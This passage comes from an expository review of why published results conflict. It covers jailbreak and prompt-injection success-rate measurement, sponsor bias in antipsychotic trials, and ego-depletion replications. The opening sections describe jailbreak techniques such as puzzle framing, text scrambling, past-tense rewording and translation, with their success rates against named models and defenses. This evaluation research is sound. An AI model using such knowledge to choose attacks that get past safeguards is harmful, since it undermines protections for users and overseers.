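More recent models show the same pattern in some settings. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection against an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

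But real attackers can't always retry. Someone who hides text in an email to one person may get only one chance, in which case the single-attempt rate describes the danger better. Luo and Han also point out that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that keep breaking the rules, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

A best-of-392 rate also assumes that someone or something can pick out the useful answer, which an attacker may be unable to do. When Chouldechova and colleagues used a separate scoring model to choose the answer, as the original paper had done, the success rate fell only slightly. But that scorer had the same kind of training as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about whether a person without expertise could choose well.

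More attempts also help less when an attack adapts quickly. AI4I (2026), whose AI Security Lab developed the software for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports that when the adaptive attacks in that paper's tests succeeded, they usually did so within the first one or two revisions, so further rounds gained the attacker little.

Some attackers want a single prompt that works on every request, for example to share online. Suppose one prompt works on half of the requests and a second prompt works on the other half. The best single prompt succeeds on 50% of requests, but under the best-of-K rule, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known jailbreak paper uses the label "Top-1" for the best single prompt's success rate, while another uses it for the best-of-K rate.

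The success rate per attempt is more useful to a company that wants to know how many attacks will get through, because the company can multiply it by the number of attempts it expects. AI4I notes that even a very low rate can mean a steady stream of harmful answers when a model handles millions of conversations a day.

The results of one large contest can support both a reassuring and an alarming headline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but contestants hijacked agents based on every model. If they had divided their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 20,900, and a 0.5% success rate would mean about 100 successful attacks.

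Even the share of successful attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

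## Thirty published jailbreak attacks rebuilt and rerun

The high success rates in attack papers might not be reproducible, which would be a simpler explanation than judges or counting rules. A paper could contain a mistake, leave out a crucial setting or report one lucky run. Its success rate would then fall when someone else ran the same attack on the same model, as has happened with many results in psychology.

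In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retested 30 jailbreak attacks from papers posted between October 2023 and December 2025. AI agents rebuilt each attack, and the researchers ran it with the original paper's requests, target model and settings, and with the same judge where they could. Half of the attacks had published success rates of 90% or more.

Three agents worked on each attack. One turned the paper into a detailed plan, copying any prompt templates word for word. A second wrote the program, and a third compared it with the plan line by line and sent it back if anything was missing or different. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could also read the original researchers' released code for 22 attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

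The released code made a large difference to some attacks. In a separate test on five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also had the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, GTA, the difference was 48.6 percentage points. The code mostly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and longer background text for role-play. So if a team rebuilds an attack from its paper alone and gets a low rate, the published rate may still be correct.

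### How close the rates came

The published rates were reproducible on the whole. On average, the new rate was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points.

The 15 attacks with published rates of 90% or more averaged 95.3% in their papers and 92.0% in the rerun. All 15 reached at least 80% in the rerun, and nine reached 90%. The average for the other 15 attacks rose from 72.8% to 76.5%. Some movement toward the middle is normal when results depend partly on chance, because the highest scores tend to include some good luck. Selective reporting could also have contributed to the drop among the top 15, but its effect was probably small because the whole drop was only about 3 points.

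The largest increase was for SATA-MLM, which hides a key word of the request and has the model fill it in. Its success rate rose from 68% to 88%, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the rebuilt version retrying more reliably than the original. The largest drop was for ISA, which rewords the request to make its purpose look harmless. Its rate fell from 72% to 56%, even though the rebuilt program's logic matched the original code. The researchers suspect the drop came from small differences in how the two programs formatted messages and limited the length of answers.

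### Limits of the rerun

The agreement is somewhat overstated because the researchers rechecked only low results. If an attack came out more than 10 points below its published rate, a more thorough agent looked for the cause and tried once to repair the program. This review covered six attacks and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Four attacks came out more than 10 points above their published rates but were not reviewed. Without the repairs, the average difference for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. That is still far too small to explain a conflict between rates near 100% and rates near 0%.

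The choice of attacks also limits the conclusion. The researchers considered only papers that used AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and they left out attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG. When a paper reported results for several models, they chose the most recent one in OpenAI's GPT family. As a result, 28 of the 30 reruns used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and they provide little evidence about whether the same papers' results for other models can be reproduced.

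GPT-4o also replaced some of the original judges, including the people who had scored three of the attacks. But most reruns kept the original paper's scoring and counting methods, so any flaws in those methods would have carried over. DeepInception's published success rate was 41.6%, and the rerun produced 42.0%. This shows that a GPT-4 judge gives about the same result twice, but not that the result is right. Nguyen and colleagues' three judges disagreed widely about this attack.

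### The same attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but only 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

These averages hide large differences between attacks. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded, while the most successful one worked 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded, but Mousetrap, which disguises the request as a multi-step puzzle, succeeded 82% of the time. The table compares the results for six attacks in their original papers with their results on the new models.

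| Attack | Published rate | Rerun on the same model | Rate on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 94% on GPT-4o | 86% | 0% on GPT-5.1 |
| Alphabet index mapping | 94% on GPT-4 | 88% | 0% on GPT-5.1 |
| AIR | 95% on GPT-4o | 100% | 78% on GPT-5.1 |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | 92% on GPT-4o | 90.6% | 94% on GPT-5.1, 0% on GPT-OSS-120B |
| EquaCode | 87.1% on GPT-4o | 96% | 2% on GPT-OSS-120B |
| Mousetrap | 87% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 82% on GPT-OSS-120B |

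The original papers tested AIR, JAIL-CON-CIT and Mousetrap on JailbreakBench requests, so the rerun changed both the requests and the model. The other three attacks used AdvBench requests both times, so the change of model is the most likely reason their success rates fell so far.

The published rates are therefore mostly reproducible, but they don't carry over to other systems. TAP's 94% success rate is for GPT-4o. A defense paper that ran TAP on GPT-5.1 could report a 0% success rate, and the two papers would seem to conflict even if the defense did nothing.

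Even which type of attack works best depends on the model. TAP belongs to a group of attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the model's answers. On GPT-4, this group averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variations. On GPT-5.1, the random-variation attacks did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for TAP's group.

Other teams' results fit this pattern. FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text in a request, had a published success rate of 100% on GPT-4o and reached 98% in the rerun. Luo and Han measured 80% on the same model, using different requests and a different judge. FlipAttack never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4, even with 36 attempts per request.

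### Many attacks against many defenses

Fang and colleagues tested only the models' own safeguards. Several other teams have also tested added defenses by running many attacks against many defenses. Each team used the same requests and judge throughout. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered by far the most models. The test in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is called Security Cube. Luo and Han's CASCADE takes the same approach, although only five of its 19 attacks and 11 of its 15 defenses were tested against each other. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes 19 attacks, 29 defenses and 14 models.

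| Study | Attacks run against defenses | Defenses | Models used to test defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 19 | 9 | 49 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Luo and Han | 5 | 11, alone or combined | 2, plus 2 newer ones for the best combinations |

Shen and colleagues found that no defense was best in every respect. Two of their defenses had opposite strengths. One rewords each request before the model reads it, and the other tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The table shows the average success rates of two attacks across all 49 models. Random search looks for a string of text that makes the model comply, and the past-tense attack asks how people used to do something harmful.

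| Defense | Random search | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 20% |
| Rewording the request | 5% | 15% |
| Safety-first instruction | 28% | 6% |

This is probably because rewording breaks up a carefully chosen string but leaves a question about the past intact. Rewording would look like much the better defense in a paper that tested only random search, and much the worse one in a paper that tested only the past-tense attack.

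These rates are much lower than those in most attack papers. TAP, for example, averaged only 9% without a defense. The rates are lower partly because Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge scored the answer 10 out of 10. They also used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for every attack that needed a model to write its prompts.

Xu and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that each defense stops:

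defense success rate = (rate without the defense − rate with it) / rate without the defense

On Llama-3-8B, the filter LlamaGuard stopped 100% of otherwise successful LLM-Adaptive attacks and 0% of otherwise successful PAIR attacks. An attack paper and a defense paper could therefore report opposite results for LlamaGuard with the same model, requests and judge if they tested different attacks.

The strongest defense in this grid was Hidden State Guard, which looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal signals. Against 11 attacks, it stopped at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on each model. But on the two models it stopped only 32% and 46% of such attempts by ActorBreaker, which spreads the request over a conversation, and 20% and 49% by MultiJail, which translates it. Without these two attacks, the defense would have looked almost perfect.

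The three grids also give different results for self-reminder, a defense that adds an instruction telling the model to behave responsibly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it stopped between 62% and 100% of each attack's successes on Llama-3-8B, but on Mistral-7B it stopped none of the successes of two attacks. Shen and colleagues found that it halved the average success rate, from 12% to 6%, while Luo and Han measured an average reduction of only 18% on two older models. Testing every attack with the same procedure makes results comparable only within a single grid.

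### Why a larger grid can still be a static test

Running a grid of attacks addresses one weakness of defense papers, which often test only a few. But if all the attacks are older than the defense or ignore how it works, adding more of them doesn't turn a static test into an adaptive one. Each result is still a lower limit on the system's vulnerability.

The three grids differ in how far their attacks adapt:

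- Shen and colleagues include attacks that revise their prompts, but they describe none that they tuned to a particular defense.
- In Xu and colleagues' design, an attack that uses feedback can revise its prompts after seeing how the defended model responds. Eight of the 13 attacks use feedback, while the other five never look at the model's answers. All 13 are general methods, not attacks designed to beat one of the five defenses.
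- Four of the five attacks that Luo and Han ran against defenses consist of fixed templates or strings. One of these is called "Adaptive" because its inventors tailored it to each model, but Luo and Han used a ready-made version. The fifth attack has a language model rewrite each request.

Luo and Han's best combination of defenses reduced the success rates of the five attacks by 97.4% on average. It reduced them by 96.3% and 100% on two newer models with a different set of requests. This is good evidence that the combination stops these attacks on a range of models. It doesn't show how well the combination would work against an attacker who had studied it, as Nasr and colleagues studied twelve other defenses before breaking most of them.

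Luo and Han chose their attacks by testing them on undefended models, and they acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that work against particular defenses. They argue that picking attacks to suit each defense could look like cherry-picking, and that running every attack against every defense would cost too much. Cherry-picking is a concern when ranking defenses, but not when testing whether a particular defense can be broken, which was the aim of Nasr and colleagues' retest.

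Averages can also mislead, because an attacker can choose the method that works. A defense that completely blocks four attacks but leaves a fifth with 13% of its original success rate still has an average reduction of 97.4%. Hidden State Guard stopped 88% of successes on Mistral-7B, averaged over the 13 attacks, but an attacker using ActorBreaker would still have succeeded on about 52% of requests. The worst result for each defense is therefore more informative than the average, although an attack tailored to the defense might succeed even more often.

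A static grid is more reliable when it shows that a defense is weak, which it can do without an adaptive attack. RPO, the added passage that Nasr and colleagues also defeated, reduced attack success rates by only 2.2% on average in Luo and Han's tests. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the average success rate was 11% with RPO and 12% without it.

Grids become less useful as models improve. Luo and Han excluded the most advanced commercial models partly because their attacks almost never succeeded against those models in trial runs, which left almost nothing for a defense to reduce.

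## Drug trials in which each sponsor's drug wins

Attack and defense papers often come from teams that hope for opposite results. Competing drug companies also hope for opposite results when they pay for trials that compare their drugs. By the early 2000s, several companies were selling newer antipsychotics, drugs that treat schizophrenia, and trials of the same two drugs sometimes reached opposite conclusions. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined these trials in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The three claims in the title can't all be true if "beats" means the same thing each time. If olanzapine relieves symptoms better than risperidone, and risperidone relieves them better than quetiapine, then olanzapine must relieve them better than quetiapine in the same kind of patient.

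The researchers found 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly. Drug companies had helped fund 33 of them. The researchers excluded two that had no abstract and one in which the company had no say in the data, which left 30 abstracts to rate. They replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and the doses with "x". Two physicians who didn't know who had paid for the trials then judged which drug each abstract favored.

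The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts. The physicians always agreed on which drug had won, but only moderately on how clearly it had won. Peer review made no apparent difference, as the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts.

When two companies test the same pair of drugs and each finds its own to be better, we can't explain the results by saying that one company has the best drug or that companies fund only the trials they expect to win. Heres and colleagues conclude that, going by these trials, "whichever company sponsors the trial produces the better antipsychotic drug".

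### How a trial can favor one drug

Two of the researchers then read the full reports and looked for anything that could have helped the sponsor's drug. They found possible sources of bias in four areas:

- **Doses.** Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without relieving symptoms any better. Some of its maker's trials used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used higher doses, in some cases up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg is more effective.
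- **Patients.** Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began comparing some of the newer drugs with it. Patients who had already taken it without success would make it look worse, but few reports said whether the trial had excluded them.
- **Statistics.** Some trials aim to show only that a drug is not much worse than its competitor. Two of them set the bar at just over 60% of the competitor's effect.
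- **Wording.** Reports often gave favorable results in detail and mentioned unfavorable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or not at all. One trial found no significant difference when it used the last available score for patients who had dropped out. Its report instead stressed an analysis of the patients who had stayed, which did show a difference.

Heres and colleagues emphasize that they have no proof that any of these features changed a result, which only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could show. They describe most of the flaws as subtle and don't accuse the companies of deliberately misleading anyone. The two researchers knew who had sponsored each trial, which may have influenced what they noticed. Company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients per group.

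### One outcome for every trial

Stefan Leucht, who had also worked on the earlier study, and his colleagues published *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* in 2009. They collected the same result from each trial, the average change in patients' total score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), and ignored the trials' conclusions. Clinicians use this scale to rate 30 symptoms, for a total between 30 and 210. Because the researchers had chosen this outcome in advance, neither they nor the sponsors could pick a different one for each trial to favor a particular drug.

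The analysis covered 78 trials with 13,558 participants. The researchers included only trials in which at least the people rating the symptoms didn't know which drug a patient was taking, because they had found that open trials favored the sponsor. They also asked manufacturers and the trials' authors for missing data.

The circle disappeared, with olanzapine reducing symptoms more than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone reducing them more than quetiapine. The table shows the average differences in PANSS points and the results when the researchers removed one company's trials. The first two confidence intervals and the results with trials removed come from the data supplement. The third interval comes from *Olanzapine versus other atypical antipsychotics for schizophrenia* (2010), a review that reports the same comparison with the same number of participants.

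| Comparison | All trials (95% confidence interval) | Without trials by the better drug's maker | Without trials by the other drug's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine over risperidone | 1.9 (0.6 to 3.3) | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Risperidone over quetiapine | 3.2 (1.1 to 5.4) | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Olanzapine over quetiapine | 3.7 (1.9 to 5.4) | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Removing a company's trials never changed which drug was ahead and moved the difference by at most 0.7 points. Five of the six results moved in the direction expected if sponsors' drugs had a slight advantage, and the sixth stayed the same. A separate test found a statistically significant effect of sponsorship for only one pair of drugs, clozapine and risperidone. Leucht and colleagues warn that such tests have little power and could easily miss a small effect.

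The differences between the drugs are also small. Antipsychotics of this type beat a placebo by about 10 points on average, and the researchers doubt that olanzapine's 1.9-point lead over risperidone matters much to patients.

### What the abstracts left out

Leucht and colleagues attribute the earlier contradictions to sponsors highlighting the benefits of their own drugs in the abstracts. Two trials funded by the maker of aripiprazole, another antipsychotic, show how this can happen. Olanzapine did 5 points better than aripiprazole on the PANSS, a symptom scale. But the lead researcher of one trial had also given a conference presentation on the two drugs' long-term effects on weight, and olanzapine tends to cause substantial weight gain. A company can truthfully report that its drug did better on weight even if it did worse on symptoms.

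The three findings in the circle can all be true. Olanzapine beats risperidone on symptoms, risperidone beats quetiapine on symptoms, and quetiapine beats olanzapine on weight, with patients on olanzapine gaining 2.7 kg more according to the 2010 review. The contradiction appears only when an abstract turns one of these results into a claim that the drug is better overall.

Selective emphasis probably explains much of the conflict, but the two studies can't show exactly how much, because the second left out open trials, added newer ones and combined small trials whose results might have differed by chance. A direct test would compare each abstract's conclusion with the PANSS result from the same trial.

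Fixing the outcome also doesn't correct a badly chosen dose. Clozapine did no better than risperidone overall, but many of the trials used low doses of clozapine. In the two trials comparing these drugs that averaged more than 400 mg of clozapine a day, clozapine did better by 6.6 points. Judging by the participant numbers, clozapine's maker sponsored one of those two trials, so the only significant sponsorship effect may partly reflect the dose. The sponsor may have been right to give more clozapine than other researchers did, but Heres and colleagues had listed its trial among those with questionable doses of risperidone.

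### The loop check

Three comparisons that form a triangle can be checked against each other. If all three are accurate and apply to similar patients, olanzapine's lead over quetiapine should equal its lead over risperidone plus risperidone's lead over quetiapine:

expected lead = 1.9 + 3.2 = 5.1 points

The trials that compared olanzapine with quetiapine directly found a lead of 3.7 points, which is 1.4 points less. To see whether this gap matters, we need its margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the intervals in the table give standard errors of about 0.7, 1.1 and 0.9. Treating the three results as independent, the standard error of the gap is

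√(0.7² + 1.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.6

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is therefore −1.7 to 4.5 points (1.4 ± 3.1). It includes zero, so chance could easily explain the mismatch.

With a margin of 3.1 points, the check would miss many small biases but would probably have detected a real circle. If quetiapine had beaten olanzapine by just 1 point in the direct trials, the gap would have been 6.1 points, about twice the margin.

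The check also can't detect a bias that affects a drug equally in all its comparisons, only one that differs between them. If every trial gave too little quetiapine, and this made the drug look 2 points worse each time, risperidone's and olanzapine's leads over it would both grow by 2 points and the sum would still work out. A single trial of all three drugs can't reveal a mismatch either, because the differences between its three averages always add up. Some trials in this analysis included all three, so the three results are not fully independent.

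### Network meta-analysis

Network meta-analysis applies the same reasoning to many drugs at once. It combines direct and indirect comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. In the example, the direct estimate of 3.7 points and the indirect estimate of 5.1, calculated through risperidone, combine to about 4.1, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 5.5. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from the direct trials alone.

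The method assumes transitivity, meaning that the groups of trials do not differ in ways that change the drugs' effects. If the trials of olanzapine against risperidone had mostly enrolled patients with mild symptoms and the other trials had enrolled severely ill patients, adding their results could be misleading. A mismatch between direct and indirect estimates, called inconsistency, is a sign that this assumption may be wrong.

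In *Comparative Efficacy and Tolerability of 15 Antipsychotic Drugs in Schizophrenia*, Leucht, Cipriani and colleagues (2013) applied the method to 212 trials with 43,049 participants. They checked 80 loops for the main outcome, overall change in symptoms, and found significant inconsistency in seven. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four. The inconsistent loops typically contained few studies, and the researchers found no important difference between the trials that could explain the inconsistency.

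The order of the three drugs stayed the same. Compared with a placebo, the effect was 0.59 standard deviations for olanzapine, 0.56 for risperidone and 0.44 for quetiapine. Olanzapine and risperidone were almost tied, with heavily overlapping margins of error. Adjusting for sponsorship didn't change the results substantially, even though drug companies ran 68% of the trials.

Huhn, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis to 402 studies in *Comparative efficacy and tolerability of 32 oral antipsychotics*. Olanzapine and risperidone were again among the drugs that reduced symptoms more than many others, and adjusting for sponsorship didn't change the ranking. For most outcomes, between 2% and 26% of the comparisons showed signs of inconsistency. For quality of life, 50% did, so the researchers used only direct comparisons for that outcome. They caution that tests for inconsistency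 have little power, and they had low or very low confidence in 92% of the symptom comparisons between two antipsychotics.

These analyses share many trials, and Leucht worked on all of them, so they don't independently confirm one another. The ranking also applies only to the outcome they measured. *Comparative efficacy and tolerability of 32 oral and long-acting injectable antipsychotics* (Schneider-Thoma, Chalkou and colleagues, 2022) compared how well the drugs prevent relapses and found no clear differences between them.

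### Does sponsorship affect the numbers too?

The strongest evidence that funding affects a drug's measured performance comes from economist Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), which compared published trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in one of three trials with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug's measured advantage was 49% larger when its own manufacturer was involved. Oostrom used standard outcomes for every trial, so selective emphasis in the abstracts can't explain the difference.

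About three quarters of the data came from antidepressant trials. Among antipsychotics, the sponsored drug did relatively better in 9 of 12 sets of comparisons, but the overall effect was not statistically significant, nor was it significantly different from the effect for antidepressants. The antipsychotic result is compatible with the small shifts that Leucht and colleagues found, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect.

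Oostrom traced most of the sponsorship effect to publication bias, since companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. Choosing the outcome measure in advance can't correct for this if the unfavorable trials are missing from the analysis. The effect was smaller among trials that sponsors had publicly registered in advance, which makes an unpublished trial easier to notice.

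### Opposite conclusions from compatible data

Heres and colleagues showed that the trials' conclusions couldn't all be right as general claims about which drug was better. They didn't show whether doses, statistics, wording or something else was responsible, and several suspected flaws turned out to matter less than they had seemed to. The cause became clearer only when researchers compared the same measurement across trials instead of relying on their conclusions.

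This was possible because most of the trials had used the PANSS. Published attack success rates are often not based on a common measure, so adding or subtracting them, as the loop check does with PANSS scores, would be meaningless unless someone first tested all the systems the same way.

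## Psychology: pooled studies against large replications

Pooling one outcome from every trial resolved most of the conflict between the antipsychotic studies, but in psychology pooling has often created conflict. The average effect across many small published experiments can be far larger than the effect that dozens of laboratories find when they run the same experiment together. The best-known case is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, so using it on one task leaves less for the next.

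Psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory in 1998. In the standard experiment, one group starts with a task that should take self-control, while a control group does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task requiring self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse. Researchers express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

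*Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010) pooled 198 published tests with 10,782 participants and found d = 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.67. At that size, the average "depleted" person does worse than about 73% of the control group. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported on 23 laboratories that ran the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people, following a plan recorded before they collected any data. The effect was 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which is too far below the earlier estimate for sampling error to explain.

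### Whether the task required self-control

In the replication's computer task, participants in the depletion group saw words and had to indicate whether each contained an "e" that wasn't next to another vowel.

Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that the replication hadn't tested the theory. In the usual pencil-and-paper version, people first cross out every "e" on a page until it becomes a habit, then must resist it when the rule changes. The replication skipped the first step, so in their view participants had no impulse to override. Participants also found the task very frustrating but not tiring. Baumeister and Vohs had approved the method beforehand, but say they did so only because the organizers had ruled out the procedures Baumeister suggested.

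This is a dispute about construct validity. The 23 laboratories may have measured the effect of this task accurately, but their result is weak evidence about ego depletion if the task didn't use up any self-control.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) argued in a commentary of the same name that participants still had to suppress an urge to respond to every "e" under time pressure, and that an earlier experiment had also left out the habit-forming step. All but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, so skeptics hadn't set out to make the experiment fail. Only three laboratories found an effect that differed from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

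In a commentary on the replication, Dang (2016) reanalyzed its data and confirmed that the depletion group was hardly more tired than the control group (d = 0.07). But people in the depletion group who had found the first task more effortful did worse on the second, a link that was absent in the control group. The link was only with effort, though Baumeister and Vohs cite it as a finding about fatigue. It is also weak evidence for depletion, because people weren't randomly assigned to find the first task hard, and those who did may simply struggle with demanding tasks.

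Baumeister and Vohs objected to the task after the results came in. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* doubts that they would have questioned it if it had produced the predicted effect. A blog post, *Replication Crisis in Psychology*, quotes a researcher from one of the participating laboratories who knew of two papers that reported depletion after an initial task of 20 trials, which perhaps took less than a minute. If the replication task was too weak to deplete anyone, positive results from even weaker tasks need another explanation.

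### A replication by the theory's supporters

Baumeister and Vohs promised a new test with procedures they trusted. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports that test, which ran in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. Specialists in ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the laboratories rated how effective and practical the tasks would be.

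In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" on a page for up to seven minutes, which built the habit that the 2016 task had lacked. On a second page, the control group kept the same rule and the depletion group got a more complicated one. Participants then tried to trace three figures, two of which were impossible to trace, and researchers recorded how long they kept trying and how many attempts they made. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote a story for five minutes, and the depletion group couldn't use words containing the letters A or N. They then answered questions that call for careful estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

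To prevent bias in the analysis, a colleague disguised the outcome data by swapping column names, and outside statisticians ran the planned tests before Vohs and Schmeichel had access to the data.

The effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. This analysis excluded 30% of participants, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but still far below 0.62. The statisticians also tested whether the data fit better with no effect or with an effect of around 0.30, about halfway between the 2010 and 2016 results. The data from the planned analysis were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if it was around 0.30.

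These tasks are harder to dismiss as too easy. The depletion group rated its first task as more effortful than the control group rated its own, with a difference of d = 3.09 in the story version and 0.46 in the version that involved crossing out letters. Yet the effect on the second task was only 0.01 in the story version and 0.12 in the other. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more effort causes more depletion.

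Supporters can still point to fatigue, which was only slightly higher in the depletion group (d = 0.24). The depletion effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. But participants gave these ratings after the second task, so doing badly on it may have influenced their answers. Effort made no significant difference this time, whereas in Dang's reanalysis effort mattered and fatigue didn't. If the sign of successful depletion changes from one dataset to the next, we can't use it to decide which experiments were valid. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the new test didn't settle the question.

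### A task of half an hour

Another multi-laboratory test, *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* (2021), found a small but significant effect of 0.10. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues used a much longer first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a sudden signal instead of toward it. They then did a second task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. The effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied between the 14 samples.

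| Study | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Hagger, Wood and colleagues (198 pooled tests) | 10,782 | 0.62 |
| Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (23 laboratories) | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues (36 laboratories) | 3,531, of whom 2,461 in the main analysis | 0.06 |
| *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* (12 laboratories) | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Dang and colleagues (14 samples, longer task) | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

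Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, says this result should settle the case, and he blames the failures of large replications partly on computerized tasks. But Vohs and colleagues had experimenters run their sessions in person and found almost no effect, while the successful 2025 test took place partly online.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in the 2021 test led by Vohs, accepts the new result but attributes it to ordinary fatigue. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that half an hour of hard mental work causes this fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original theory claimed that a few minutes of self-control were enough. On Inzlicht's view, all the older findings about brief tasks need to be tested again.

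An effect of about 0.3 after half an hour is compatible with an effect near zero after a few minutes. But it can't confirm the 2010 average, which was twice as large even though the tasks were typically much shorter.

### Publication bias

The most likely reason for the high average is publication bias, in which a study's results affect whether it gets published. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, give an example from medicine, where drug companies' interests add to the problem. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 51% had positive results, compared with 94% of the 50 that journals published. The average effect was 0.31 in all the registered trials and 0.41 in the published ones.

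Small studies make this bias worse. The average ego-depletion test had about 54 participants, or 27 per group if split evenly. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about d = 0.55 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, a typical study can be published only if it finds an effect at least that large, whatever the true effect is.

Some researchers had struggled to find the effect before they examined the literature. Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that he and Chatzisarantis had trouble replicating it in their laboratory but noticed that many others had succeeded, so they decided to do the meta-analysis. Carter and McCullough also failed to produce it in their experiments.

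Statisticians can try to correct a pooled result for such bias. One method plots each study's effect against its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies, and fits a line:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The intercept b₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. For the 2010 data, Carter and McCullough got −0.10, not significantly different from zero. A version that uses the squared standard error gave 0.25, and an older method that fills in studies presumed missing gave about 0.5. They prefer −0.10 because simulations favor the unsquared version when its result isn't significantly different from zero. On the published antidepressant trials, their preferred procedure gave 0.29, close to the 0.31 in the full set. Even so, the same 198 tests can support conclusions from no effect to a medium-sized one, depending on the correction.

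Supporters of the theory dispute the method and the data. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* criticizes a later meta-analysis by Carter and colleagues for discarding most of the published studies and relying heavily on unpublished ones from a small group of researchers. Even the studies in that meta-analysis had an average effect of 0.43 before correction.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014), in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"*, asked why almost no published studies had found the opposite effect. If the true effect were zero, chance should produce results in both directions. They thought journals would welcome opposite results because these would support rival theories.

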